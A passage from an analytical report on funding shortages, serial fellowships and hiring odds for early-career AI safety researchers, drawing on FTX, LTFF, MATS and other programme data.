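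The lack of accounts doesn't show that few researchers were distressed. The forum post announcing the end of the deadline urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. For two years, a grantee who described their finances in public could have been helping those lawyers. That must have made it harder to ask other grantees for advice, and it would also have kept the most worried people from writing publicly about their situation.

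### The shortages that followed

FTX's collapse probably contributed to the fall in the LTFF's acceptance rate in 2023, because people who had lost one funder were applying to those that remained, just as Open Philanthropy was becoming more selective. But it can't fully explain the fall, since the number of people looking for grants was growing anyway.

The clawback itself doesn't seem to have drained the LTFF. About $750,000 of the FTX money that Effective Ventures repaid had been meant for the LTFF, but Effective Ventures said it wouldn't use other donors' gifts to its projects to pay the settlement.

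AI Safety Camp ran short of money around the start of 2024. The programme had been running since 2018 and gave newcomers a part-time, online way to try research. One former participant guessed that it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS. Its organisers asked former participants for donations and received some, including €5,000 from one person.

People disagreed about why the camp's usual funders had stopped paying. Sceptics suspected that the funders had a good reason, and pointed to the camp's few publications and lack of well-known mentors. Supporters replied that the camp was meant to train beginners rather than produce papers, and that many of its alumni now worked in the field. When money is short, outsiders can rarely tell whether a funder rejected a project on its merits or for lack of money, and the applicant may not know either.

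Apart Research, which runs short research competitions and helps people around the world turn their projects into publishable work, had to appeal for money in 2025. It had expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, but the growth stopped. It had also been confident of another LTFF grant. The application was the second-highest rated of those its grant investigator handled, but the fund was short of money and rejected it because of the size of the request.

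Apart found it fairly easy to raise money for specific technical projects but much harder to raise it for general running costs and training, which only three funders regularly paid for on a large scale. Insecure funding at an organisation like this also affects staff whose contracts depend on the next grant and newcomers who are counting on a place in its programmes. By then, cuts to US government science funding were also sending more academics to private funders.

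These shortages developed more slowly than the FTX collapse and did not affect existing grants. Researchers could partly anticipate them, although Apart's experience suggests that even an established organisation with several funders could misjudge how much money was left.

### The LTFF closes

The LTFF closed in 2026 mainly because its managers believed that they could do more good in other roles, and that full-time staff would be better at processing large numbers of small grants. A shortage of money had little to do with it. When the fund started in 2017, few other funders supported AI safety. By 2026 several had their own programmes, and the managers were regularly advising new funders. So one of the main sources of small grants to individuals disappeared as donors were preparing to give much more.

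The managers closed the LTFF carefully, giving its applicants far more protection than Future Fund grantees had when that fund collapsed. With applicants' permission, they moved almost all pending applications to Lightcone Commons, the funding platform Habryka had recently started. They decided to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance under their own oversight, mainly through the platform's first round. The rest became the Transformative AI Fund's seed grant of about $1 million, which suggests that the LTFF had roughly $4 million left.

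Lightcone Commons planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost. The first donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving.

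A single round of that size would equal about 40% to 70% of everything the LTFF ever gave away. But individuals compete in it with charities, companies and political advocacy groups, so an independent researcher can't tell from the total how much is available to individuals. Combining donors also means that a project's funding no longer depends on one person's opinion, but many applicants' funding now depends on the same timetable and the same group of evaluators.

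### Would AI wealth end the insecurity?

Many people in the field expect a wave of donations from founders and employees of AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. Even the lower figure is more than 90 times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety grants in 2025. The estimate covers all causes, but Ransohoff expects much of the early money to support efforts to make the transition to advanced AI go well. If researchers are insecure because of a lack of money, these donations could greatly reduce the problem.

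EA Funds itself doesn't expect money to be the main constraint. It argues that "what's scarce is organizations," because large sums can only do much good if there are groups able to hire people and run projects. In its view, the field already has plenty of ways to find and train individuals, such as fellowships, courses and study grants, but does much less to help new organisations start. EA Funds had an interest in this conclusion, since it was asking for donations to a fund for early-stage projects when it wrote this. But the argument is plausible, and the closure of the LTFF supports the point that money alone doesn't keep a source of small grants open.

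If the argument is right, the new money could help early-career researchers by creating jobs. A hundred new organisations with ten staff each would roughly double the size of the field. But these organisations would take years to build, and founders are hard to find.

The first of those jobs may not be very secure either. A $150,000 grant, about the most the Transformative AI Fund typically makes, could pay two people $75,000 each for a year if the organisation had no other costs. Their contracts might have no end date, but their employer would have to raise more money within twelve months. For the founder, this could be much like living on a personal grant while also being responsible for someone else's salary.

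Another risk is that much of the expected wealth consists of shares in a small number of AI companies. If their value fell sharply, many donors could cut their giving at the same time, even without fraud. Relying on several donors is safer than relying on the single fortune behind the Future Fund, but the advantage is much smaller if all their fortunes depend on the same industry. Donors could reduce the risk by selling some shares early and setting aside cash for the full length of each grant.

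Some funders are already budgeting around expected future wealth. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. It said it did so mainly because it increasingly expects more donations in the future, but called the increase a one-off and warned that later funding was far from guaranteed. EA Funds wants a similar surge for AI. That could be worthwhile, since organisations take time to build. But people who take jobs or grants during a temporary surge could lose their funding if the expected donors give less or arrive late.

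More money would probably make first grants easier to win and some gaps between grants shorter. It would make researchers secure only if funders also committed it for longer, for example through two-year grants or a few months of pay after a grant ends. In its launch announcement, the Transformative AI Fund promises quick, reliable decisions and regular public reports, but doesn't say how long its grants will last.

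## Moving from one temporary position to the next

Many early-career researchers lose their income every few months because their positions end on schedule, even when no fund collapses or closes. Serial temporary work means moving from one fixed-term position to another and having to compete for each.

Training can involve fixed-term positions too. An apprentice electrician's contract has an end date, but an apprentice who does well can usually expect steady work afterwards. Someone who does well in serial temporary work usually gets a chance to apply for another temporary position. The same ten-week fellowship can be training for one fellow and one in a series of temporary positions for another, and they may not know which it was until months later.

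### The usual sequence

Technical researchers often start with an online course, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot. They may then volunteer, attend a technical bootcamp called ARENA, or do a part-time project through SPAR. The next step is a full-time fellowship, perhaps with an extension, followed by a job, a PhD, a grant or another fellowship, though few people take every step.

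Pay for full-time fellowships varies a lot. MATS will pay $6,400 a month from January 2027, up from $5,000 in autumn 2026. *PrincInt (PIBBSS) opportunities* advertised a three-month London fellowship at $4,000 a month. The fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience and economics with AI safety mentors. Anthropic pays far more, at $3,850 a week for four months. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the total at just over $65,000. Anthropic's fellows also get some benefits, depending on the country, but the company doesn't sponsor their visas or promise them a job.

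| Position | Length | Pay | Total before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | about $11,500, plus housing, meals and travel |
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | about $17,700, plus housing, meals and travel |
| PIBBSS fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | $4,000 a month | $12,000, plus housing support |
| Anthropic fellowship, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $65,000 |
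| MATS extension | 6 to 12 months | $7,680 a month | about $46,000 to $92,000 |

Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, offers extensions of up to six months and granted about 90% of requests in its last cohort.

A researcher could do a Pivotal fellowship with a six-month extension, then a ten-week MATS fellowship with a twelve-month extension. With no gaps, that would add up to a little over 22 months of paid research, and the researcher would have to be selected four times. The PIBBSS notice also advertised a two-year postdoc in mathematics for AI safety, which lasts slightly longer and requires being selected only once.

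### Applying for the next position during the present one

Applications for the autumn 2026 MATS fellowship closed on 7 June, 16 weeks before the start date, a wait longer than the fellowship itself. Applications for the winter cohort closed on 6 September, three weeks before the autumn fellows began, so autumn fellows who wanted a winter place as a fallback had to apply with no results from the fellowship to show. Other programmes have similar timetables. OpenAI closed applications for its pilot on 3 May, promised answers by 25 July and set the start for 14 September.

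An extension lets fellows avoid some of this and gives them time to finish something. In a retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that almost all the participants stayed on because ten weeks had only been enough to get their research started and left them far from publishable results. About three quarters eventually published a paper, blog post or codebase. So one reason for taking a second temporary position is that the first was too short to produce the evidence employers want.

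Employers also have reasons to prefer people who have already held such positions. In late 2025, 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders told MATS in interviews that senior researchers can supervise only a few juniors each, so their organisations look for people who need little supervision. They most trust a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate, and a fellowship is a good way to get one.

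Some interviewees thought even three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. MATS runs fellowships and has an interest in finding them useful, which makes this criticism more credible. It suggests that an employer can gain by waiting until someone has held several temporary positions. The employer loses little by waiting for the extra evidence, while the researcher spends another year without a lasting job.

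### What happened to earlier fellows

The largest set of career data comes from an analysis of the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes whose graduates might plausibly go straight into a job. Of these fellows, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship at some point, and 11.1% had done another after the programme.

The share of people who went on to another fellowship varied by programme. It was 17 of 84 (20.2%) at ERA, a research fellowship, and 12 of 62 (19.4%) at the Talos Network, which concentrates on placing people in policy jobs. At MATS it was only 15 of 218 (6.9%), although 15.1% had done a fellowship beforehand. People may therefore be using ERA as a step towards more competitive programmes, in which case a second fellowship is a kind of promotion. One reader compared repeated fellowships to the internships students do at different companies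 before graduating.

The 11.1% probably understates how many people move from one temporary position to the next. The profiles represent perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people may leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn. Recent fellows have had little time to do a second fellowship. More importantly, the analysis counted only fellowships, so someone who went from MATS to an extension and then to a six-month grant would appear to have done just one.

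The 2024 MATS retrospective covers a much smaller group in more detail. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants. Its percentages correspond to six people doing independent research, four in PhDs, one who had co-founded an organisation and three who had no paid position of any kind. The retrospective is inconsistent about how many had joined existing organisations. The percentage in the body corresponds to three people at established organisations, but the summary lists only one at a technical safety organisation. The larger number may include people whose jobs weren't in safety, such as one who took a technical role at a leading AI company.

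Most of the group had wanted to work at such a company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs and partly to its own failure to prepare people for leaving. In a survey of 16 participants at the end of the extension, most of those considering independent research were worried about its stability. A few people wondered whether their best realistic option was to do MATS again.

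Three of the 18 people in the follow-up were unemployed, but with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 39%. That interval accounts for chance, but not for differences between the people who took part and those who didn't. The other 18 may have been busy with new jobs, or reluctant to report that they had none.

A later, larger survey is no better a guide to job security. MATS received 123 responses from alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. It could match 106 of the responses to a cohort, and 33 of those came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so many respondents had only just finished the program, if they had finished at all.

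Asked what they thought they had gained, 32 alumni in the survey mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. One would expect training to improve skills, but a stronger CV and a reference are mostly useful for applying for something else.

### Staying in the field without a stable job

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 are working in AI safety or security. Its newer figure is 75%, for those who finished before 2026. The two groups differ, so the drop doesn't show that alumni are leaving faster. The analysis of LinkedIn profiles also found about 80% across all nine programmes, but it relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements about who counted as working in AI safety.

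In these percentages, an alumnus with two months left on a grant counts the same as one with a permanent contract. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, from 2024, quotes an alumnus who was working on a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship at another organisation. That person was still in the field but had not found a lasting position.

Of the 18 people in the 2024 follow-up, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and four more were doing some safety-related work. That means 83% were still in the field, slightly more than among MATS alumni in general, but no more than three had jobs at established organisations. The four PhD students probably had several years of security, while the six independent researchers depended on grants, savings or other work.

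### Is AI safety like the market for postdocs?

In 2026, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI safety has a gig economy much like the market for postdocs, the temporary research jobs that many scientists take after a PhD. The commenter was replying to someone who believed that AI safety lacked academia's job insecurity because it was comparatively well funded.

The argument begins with the 2,000 to 2,500 temporary research fellowship places expected in 2026, plus about 300 for other kinds of work. Several hundred fellows are probably at work on an average day, so this premise holds.

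The commenter also argued that people have to go through selection repeatedly. The evidence included the LinkedIn analysis and a MATS director's statement that 63% of all past fellows had applied for independent research funding immediately after the programme, a much higher share than the 11.1% who went on to another fellowship. But in 2024, fellows generally had to win a grant from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy before they could take an extension. MATS now pays for extensions itself, so many people who would once have needed an outside funder can stay with the programme. They still face another selection decision, though an easier one.

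The commenter cited the MATS interviews as evidence that organisations hire mainly senior people and that AI companies fill most vacancies from within. The interviews support the first claim, although they record impressions rather than counts. The second is too broad, because MATS found that these companies hire heavily from within for jobs that involve building safety measures into products and require years of software engineering experience, but are more open to outsiders in safety research.

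The commenter concluded from this that an 80% retention rate mostly means people moving from one temporary position to another. This is the weakest step in the argument. The 2024 follow-up is consistent with this conclusion, but it covers 18 people from one cohort, and nobody has published what share of the 80% have permanent contracts. If the conclusion is right, early-career AI safety researchers may be less secure than postdocs, whose contracts usually run for a year or more.

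Pay is the most obvious difference between the two markets, and the commenter conceded that some fellowships pay well. Good pay gives researchers security if they can save some of it. Someone on a MATS extension who spends $5,000 of the monthly $7,680 would save about $32,000 in a year before tax, enough to live on for another six months. The comparison with postdocs is therefore too pessimistic for people who get long extensions. A ten-week fellowship provides much less security, since a fellow who saved the whole $11,500 could live on it for only a little over two months at $5,000 a month.

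The field's youth might also explain the pattern. New organisations need time to grow before they can offer many permanent jobs, and MATS alumni alone have founded more than 30 initiatives. Longer positions are starting to appear. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with a two-year staff position for people who would otherwise do a PhD or postdoc. Residents also get four to eight weeks of support when they leave, unlike fellows on most short grants. But the Residency will take at most 30 people a year, fewer than two for every hundred fellowship places, and it is meant for experienced researchers.

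The field will not necessarily offer beginners more security as it matures. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of it. If they are right, the number of organisations could grow without an increase in entry-level jobs.

The best evidence against the gig-economy argument is that many fellows find jobs. Anthropic says over 40% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts received full-time offers, and Rumage gives a range of 25 to 50%. For those who accept, the fellowship was training that led to a job. Pivotal lists the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among the places where its 129 alumni have worked. It also lists PhD programmes and Anthropic's fellowship, but doesn't say how many people went to each.

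The commenter is right that AI safety has many temporary positions, that they are typically much shorter than postdocs, and that some people go through several. It is unknown whether going through several is typical. Finding out would require following whole cohorts for several years and recording when each person's contract or grant was due to end.

### Unpaid work before the first position

A series of temporary positions often begins with unpaid work. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months at this stage. Marais, a freelance web designer, began by volunteering for two organisations. The work for one was interviewing users and redesigning an events page. The work for the other was rebranding and rebuilding the whole website and setting up a database of signatures. Marais also took a course, went to a conference in London and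 sought career advice, while doing commercial work to get by.

Marais had spent those months treating paid work "like a side project", and by June 2026 had promising leads but no contract. Marais is not a researcher, and people in design, communications or operations have far fewer fellowships to apply for, so unpaid projects may matter more to them. But researchers do unpaid work too. John Wentworth did so for about a year before his first grant.

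*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. Most reported putting hundreds of hours into activities such as applications, courses and conferences. One had spent nights and weekends building tools for evaluating AI systems, without pay. Another offered to volunteer and found even that hard to arrange. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may have been more frustrated than the average newcomer.

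Unpaid work can help both the newcomer and the organisation. The newcomer learns how the field operates and gets something to show employers. A hiring manager who replied to Marais thought the best thing an applicant could do was demonstrate success at the job in question, and a designer can do that with a finished website. The organisation sees the person's work before committing any money.

An organisation that can get a website redesigned for free has less reason to pay for the next one. One reader doubted that generalists could be in short supply if they had to work for months without pay to get a job, and compared the field to publishing, which is famously hard to enter. Marais had heard "whispers of exploitation", though he gave no specific cases, and thought the danger arose because people are worried about AI, need to do free work to get paid work, and are expected to make sacrifices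 for the cause.

A third reader suggested that organisations offer newcomers short contracts, for example to write a communications strategy or improve a recruitment process. This would create more temporary positions, but it would clearly be better for someone now doing the same work unpaid.

### Who can afford the uncertainty

Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, replied to Marais by asking whether the system is "unintentionally selecting for people who can afford extended periods of uncertainty". Alston had watched capable professionals spend months studying, networking and volunteering, then give up and take jobs elsewhere. One of Alston's career mentors was leaving the field because they had family obligations and needed to earn an income.

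Marais thought this was a good point but wondered whether some selection of this kind might be appropriate in a field that depends on fairly few donors. That view has some merit, because funding gaps like those after FTX collapsed will probably recur, and people who find them unbearable may be better off learning this before they resign from a secure job.

However, someone who can tolerate uncertainty may not be able to afford it. Suppose two equally determined people each have $30,000 in savings and no income while they try to enter the field. One lives alone on $2,500 a month and can last a year. The other supports a family on $6,000 a month and has to stop after five months, before reaching the point Marais had reached in June. The field would lose the second person because of household expenses, not a lack of patience or ability. Free housing and meals at MATS reduce this disadvantage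 for those who win a place, though a parent may still be unable to move to Berkeley for ten weeks.

Nobody has published data on the savings and dependants of people who enter AI safety and those who give up, so Alston's question remains open. Alumni surveys can't settle it because they leave out people who run out of money before their first fellowship.

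## Repeated rejection in a crowded hiring market

People looking for a first position in AI safety, or for the next one after a fellowship, usually apply many times and are rejected most of the time. They lose the hours or weeks they spent on each failed application, often without learning why they were rejected. However, they may not lose income, as they would if a grant renewal were refused.

### The odds of an offer

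The 2026 interviews covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead AI safety organisations or help them find staff. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post, which means about 0.15% of applications could succeed. This was the largest number the interviewers mentioned, and it includes people who sent a CV in a few minutes as well as serious applicants.

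MATS has published much better data. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that the programme accepted 15% of 429 applicants. MATS now puts its acceptance rate at about 4–7%. The programme had 63 fellows that winter and made 126 offers for summer 2026, but applications grew fivefold over the same period.

The summer 2026 figures come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of a set of unsigned, apparently internal analyses. A stream here is a mentor or small group of mentors with their own research topic.

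| Stage | Applicants left | Share of all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Comparisons between years are rough, partly because the acceptance rate depends on which applicants are counted. In summer 2025, it was 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage, but about 7% of those who completed all the stages. The number of applicants also has not risen steadily. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, and 2,210 (including a few duplicates) for the tenth, in summer 2026.

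Other fellowships may be harder to get into. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many of their acceptance rates below 3%, based on research that was unpublished at the time, so readers couldn't check which programmes it covered or how it counted applicants. The figure is plausible, since one programme estimates its own rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, and people familiar with others have given rates of 2% or less.

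When programmes each accept 3% of their applicants, the share of people who get into at least one can be higher. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places. Every programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 300 people (30%) get a fellowship. Nobody has published how many different people submitted the applications, so the true share is unknown.

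For jobs, the nearest equivalent is a count of vacancies. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) lists 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Four of them (about 6%) were clearly open to early-career applicants, because the title contained a word like "junior" or "fellow" or the advert asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the rest gave no sign either way, so some may have been open to beginners. Only 11 adverts stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

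The count covers only organisations whose vacancies a computer can read automatically, and it misses jobs filled without advertising. Because it covers a single day, it also exaggerates the share of senior roles if they take longer to fill. If an organisation advertises one junior and one senior job every month, and fills the junior jobs in one month but the senior ones in six, its website will show one junior vacancy and six senior ones on an average day, although it hires equal numbers of each. The count is therefore better evidence of what a job-seeker finds on a given day than of who gets hired over a year.

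### Months of tests, and little feedback

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes its author's 22-hour application to MATS, which ended without an offer. The general form took 4 hours, applications to particular streams took 13, a coding test 2 and a work test 3. MATS also asked for two references. The paper still recommends taking care over the general form, because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers.

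Whether this is worth the time depends on what else the applicant could do with it. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* argues that low rates put too many people off. Some applicants have a better chance than average, and those with free time or badly paid alternatives give up little by trying. In expected-value terms, applying makes sense if

chance of acceptance × extra value of the place > hours spent × value of an hour

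If an applicant's time is worth $30 an hour, 22 hours are worth $660. With a 5.7% chance of getting a place, applying breaks even only if the place is worth about $11,600 more than the applicant's next best option. That is roughly the whole stipend for the autumn 2026 programme, so for someone who could earn as much elsewhere, whether applying is worthwhile depends on how much the fellowship helps their career. The expected cost is lower than this estimate assumes, because most applicants drop out before the work test and spend fewer hours.

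Readers of that article pointed out two drawbacks that the simple version leaves out. Some people already submit as many applications as they have energy for, so each new one replaces another application rather than free time. Rejections are also demotivating, which makes the next application harder to write.

Job applications can take much longer. One senior professional in the 2026 interviews went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial, which was more than this person would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. The same candidate came across forms that were supposed to take half an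 hour but required several essays.

Even if such cases are unusual, an eight-month process is especially difficult for someone on short-term funding. It lasts longer than a typical six-month grant, and the candidate may have to accept or decline other temporary positions before hearing the result.

Seven interviewees complained about the lack of feedback. Candidates at every stage often learned little or nothing about why they had failed, and what they did hear could be too cautious to be useful. They couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time, so they didn't know whether to take a course, rewrite their CV or try again in six months.

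Employers have a practical reason for saying so little. Five minutes of feedback for each of 670 applicants would take 56 hours. There are faster methods, and at least one organisation has tried giving general feedback to everyone who left at the same stage. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends different letters for different groups, so that promising applicants know what to do next. It treats people who can't get a visa or can't afford to come as a separate group, since their problem isn't talent. Zurek suggests telling people when they met the standard and lost only because there weren't enough places. That would take one extra sentence and would be especially useful to some applicants.

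Candidates don't give employers much feedback either. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation because it was also a reference for them and was in close contact with other organisations they might apply to later.

### Why more applications help less than they should

A natural response to low odds is to apply to more places. Suppose each application has a 5% chance of success and the results are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that *n* applications all fail is 0.95ⁿ, so

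chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each application has an independent 5% chance of success, it takes 14 applications to have a better-than-even chance (51.2%) of at least one success, and 45 to reach 90%. If each took 22 hours, 14 would take 308 hours, or nearly eight full working weeks.

Real applications aren't independent, because a person's CV, publications and referees barely change from one to the next. A record that looks weak to one employer will probably look weak to others. In an extreme case, half of applicants might have a 10% chance with each application and the other half no chance at all. The average is still 5%, but an applicant who doesn't know which group they belong to now has only a 39% chance of success from 14 applications, and no number of applications can raise that chance above 50%.

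MATS's own data show something similar. In summer 2026, applicants who got far enough could choose how many streams to apply to. According to MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, mentors ranked 18.7% of those who applied to three to five streams and only 23.2% of those who applied to more than 20. If results were independent across streams, the first figure would imply a chance of about 5% per stream, and someone who applied to 26 streams would have about a three in four chance of being ranked.

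The people who applied most widely also had higher average scores in the central review, so one would expect them to do better for that reason alone. They may have spent less time on each application or included topics that didn't suit them, which would explain part of the gap. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that each application is an independent chance of success.

Mentors don't all want the same thing, however. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking of its applicants with their central scores. The correlation ranged from −0.60 to +0.88 across streams. Most streams ranked only 5 to 13 people, so much of this variation could be chance, but some probably reflects real differences in what mentors look for. Applying to a few employers who want different things may therefore help more than applying to many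 who want the same thing.

### What an applicant can learn from a rejection

Rejections are weaker evidence of inability than they feel. Suppose 20 of the applicants for one post are qualified. However well the employer chooses, it has to turn down 19 of them. Twenty is a plausible number, since one hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance, though not all of them would have passed the later tests.

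Now take an applicant who thinks there is a 50% chance that they are qualified. If they are, their chance of rejection is 19 in 20, or 95%. If they aren't, assume it is 100%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives

chance of being qualified after one rejection = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

After ten independent rejections of this kind, 0.95 becomes 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the applicant's belief that they are good enough falls to about 37%. They should be less confident than before, but far from certain that they aren't good enough.

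The calculation assumes that employers never hire unqualified people, that they choose at random among the qualified ones, and that each has 20 qualified applicants. If employers sometimes hired unqualified people, a rejection would be even weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that employers' decisions about a qualified applicant are independent of each other. If ten employers dislike the same thing about a CV, their rejections may be hardly more informative than one, though an eleventh employer will probably dislike it too.

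The stage at which an applicant is rejected also matters, and the calculation ignores it. Suppose an initial screen passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Failing it would lower an applicant's belief that they are qualified from 50% to 20%. If the screen instead passes 55% of qualified applicants and 45% of unqualified ones, failing it would lower that belief only to 45%. Initial screens in AI safety are often quick, with estimates ranging from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate.

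People who hire researchers disagree about how accurately a rejection reflects an applicant's readiness. One, who had applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 and later ran hiring for an organisation, advised applicants to treat a rejection without an interview as a clear sign that they weren't ready, and to spend about six months building skills. Another researcher, who had screened many CVs, thought this was wrong because the process was so noisy. He gave his own applicants a ten-hour task, found it far more informative than their CVs, and accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper.

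Some rejected applicants do better later. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have improved, or learned to write better applications. But people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so the difference doesn't mean that reapplying more than doubles anyone's chances.

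### Can there be a talent shortage when hundreds apply?

AI safety organisations often say they can't find enough good people, while applicants with long careers behind them can't get an interview. Part of the explanation is that the organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise others. If a team's only senior researcher can supervise three juniors and already has three, the team has to reject the next 300 juniors who apply, even if all of them are excellent, and it still badly needs a second senior researcher.

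This explains why beginners get so many rejections, but not why organisations also reject people with 15 or 20 years' experience in operations, policy or management, areas where those organisations report shortages. Employers and their critics disagree mainly about these rejections of experienced people.

Employers argue that hiring the wrong person is worse than hiring nobody. In a small organisation, a manager may spend months supervising someone who doesn't work out. MATS applies similar reasoning to fellows. Rocket and colleagues wrote that the programme would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant," because mentors' time was its scarcest resource. Of the mentors MATS surveyed, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects. Rocket and colleagues also described the applicants who narrowly missed a place as "generally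 quite talented".

Employers also told MATS that AI was strengthening their preference for people who need little supervision, because automation raises the standard a human researcher has to meet. For operations jobs, employers often want both long experience and a good understanding of AI safety. Zurek thinks most candidates have only one of the two. Many of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

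The number of applications is also a poor measure of how many suitable people applied. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advert too perfectly to be true, and candidates who couldn't discuss the experience they claimed when called. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 37% of the applicants it checked. On the question that most people answered, mentors ranked 5.1% of those with flagged answers and 9.7% of those whose answers looked human. The tool makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English, so it may have flagged some honest applicants.

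Critics reply that employers consider the harm a bad hire can do but overlook the harm of leaving a job unfilled. Some vacancies stay open for months, although many people in the field believe there is little time left to make AI safe. Several interviewees found this caution odd in a field that takes big risks when it gives out grants. One reader with a background in financial services thought a few bad hires were a normal part of doing business, and that employers could limit the harm through a consistent process and good management.

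They also think the criteria are too vague. One organisation asked a recruiter to screen candidates for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, without defining any of them. Another organisation's work test was built around a different skill from the one its job advert emphasised. Nine of the candidates interviewed didn't know which achievements employers were looking for. One tried describing the same career in different ways, depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about competence or about commitment to AI safety.

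The most serious criticism is that employers mistake familiarity with the community for ability. Five of the seven interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested this familiarity, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid. The specialist replied that people in public health constantly have to act on new problems without enough information.

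The data on references are weaker evidence for the critics than they first appear. According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and only 7.2% of those who didn't. But the second group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom had dropped out early. Excluding them raises the second figure to about 8.9%. The gap is still large, but a referee from a safety organisation may have seen the applicant do good research, in which case mentors would be right to take the reference into account.

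Some employers say they learned to be cautious after hiring experienced outsiders who didn't work out. Others doubt that the problem is common. One experienced hiring manager couldn't imagine how someone who really cared about the mission could fail to show it, and had hired several people with little connection to the community. But the same manager said that two or three of four such people might not have been hired if someone else had read their CVs. This suggests that even a team open to outsiders can lose good ones by chance.

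### Evidence that could settle the dispute

MATS has tested part of its selection process, and its overview of the results (MATS, 2026) reports that a coding test predicted who got a place in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the available information from the applications together explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third, so the applications did not account for most of the differences in mentors' ratings.

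This supports the critics less than it seems to, because the data cover only people who got in, between 55 and 67 per cohort. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but that doesn't mean short people would do just as well. Similarly, a coding test could be useless for ranking fellows and still be good at keeping out people who can't program. MATS's analysts thought that applications could identify the weakest candidates, but that choosing between the strongest was largely guesswork.

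References from AI safety organisations did modestly better. They were somewhat related to later ratings, but most of this relationship overlapped with other information in the application. So knowing people in the field seems to have some relevance to performance, but less than the difference in ranking rates suggests.

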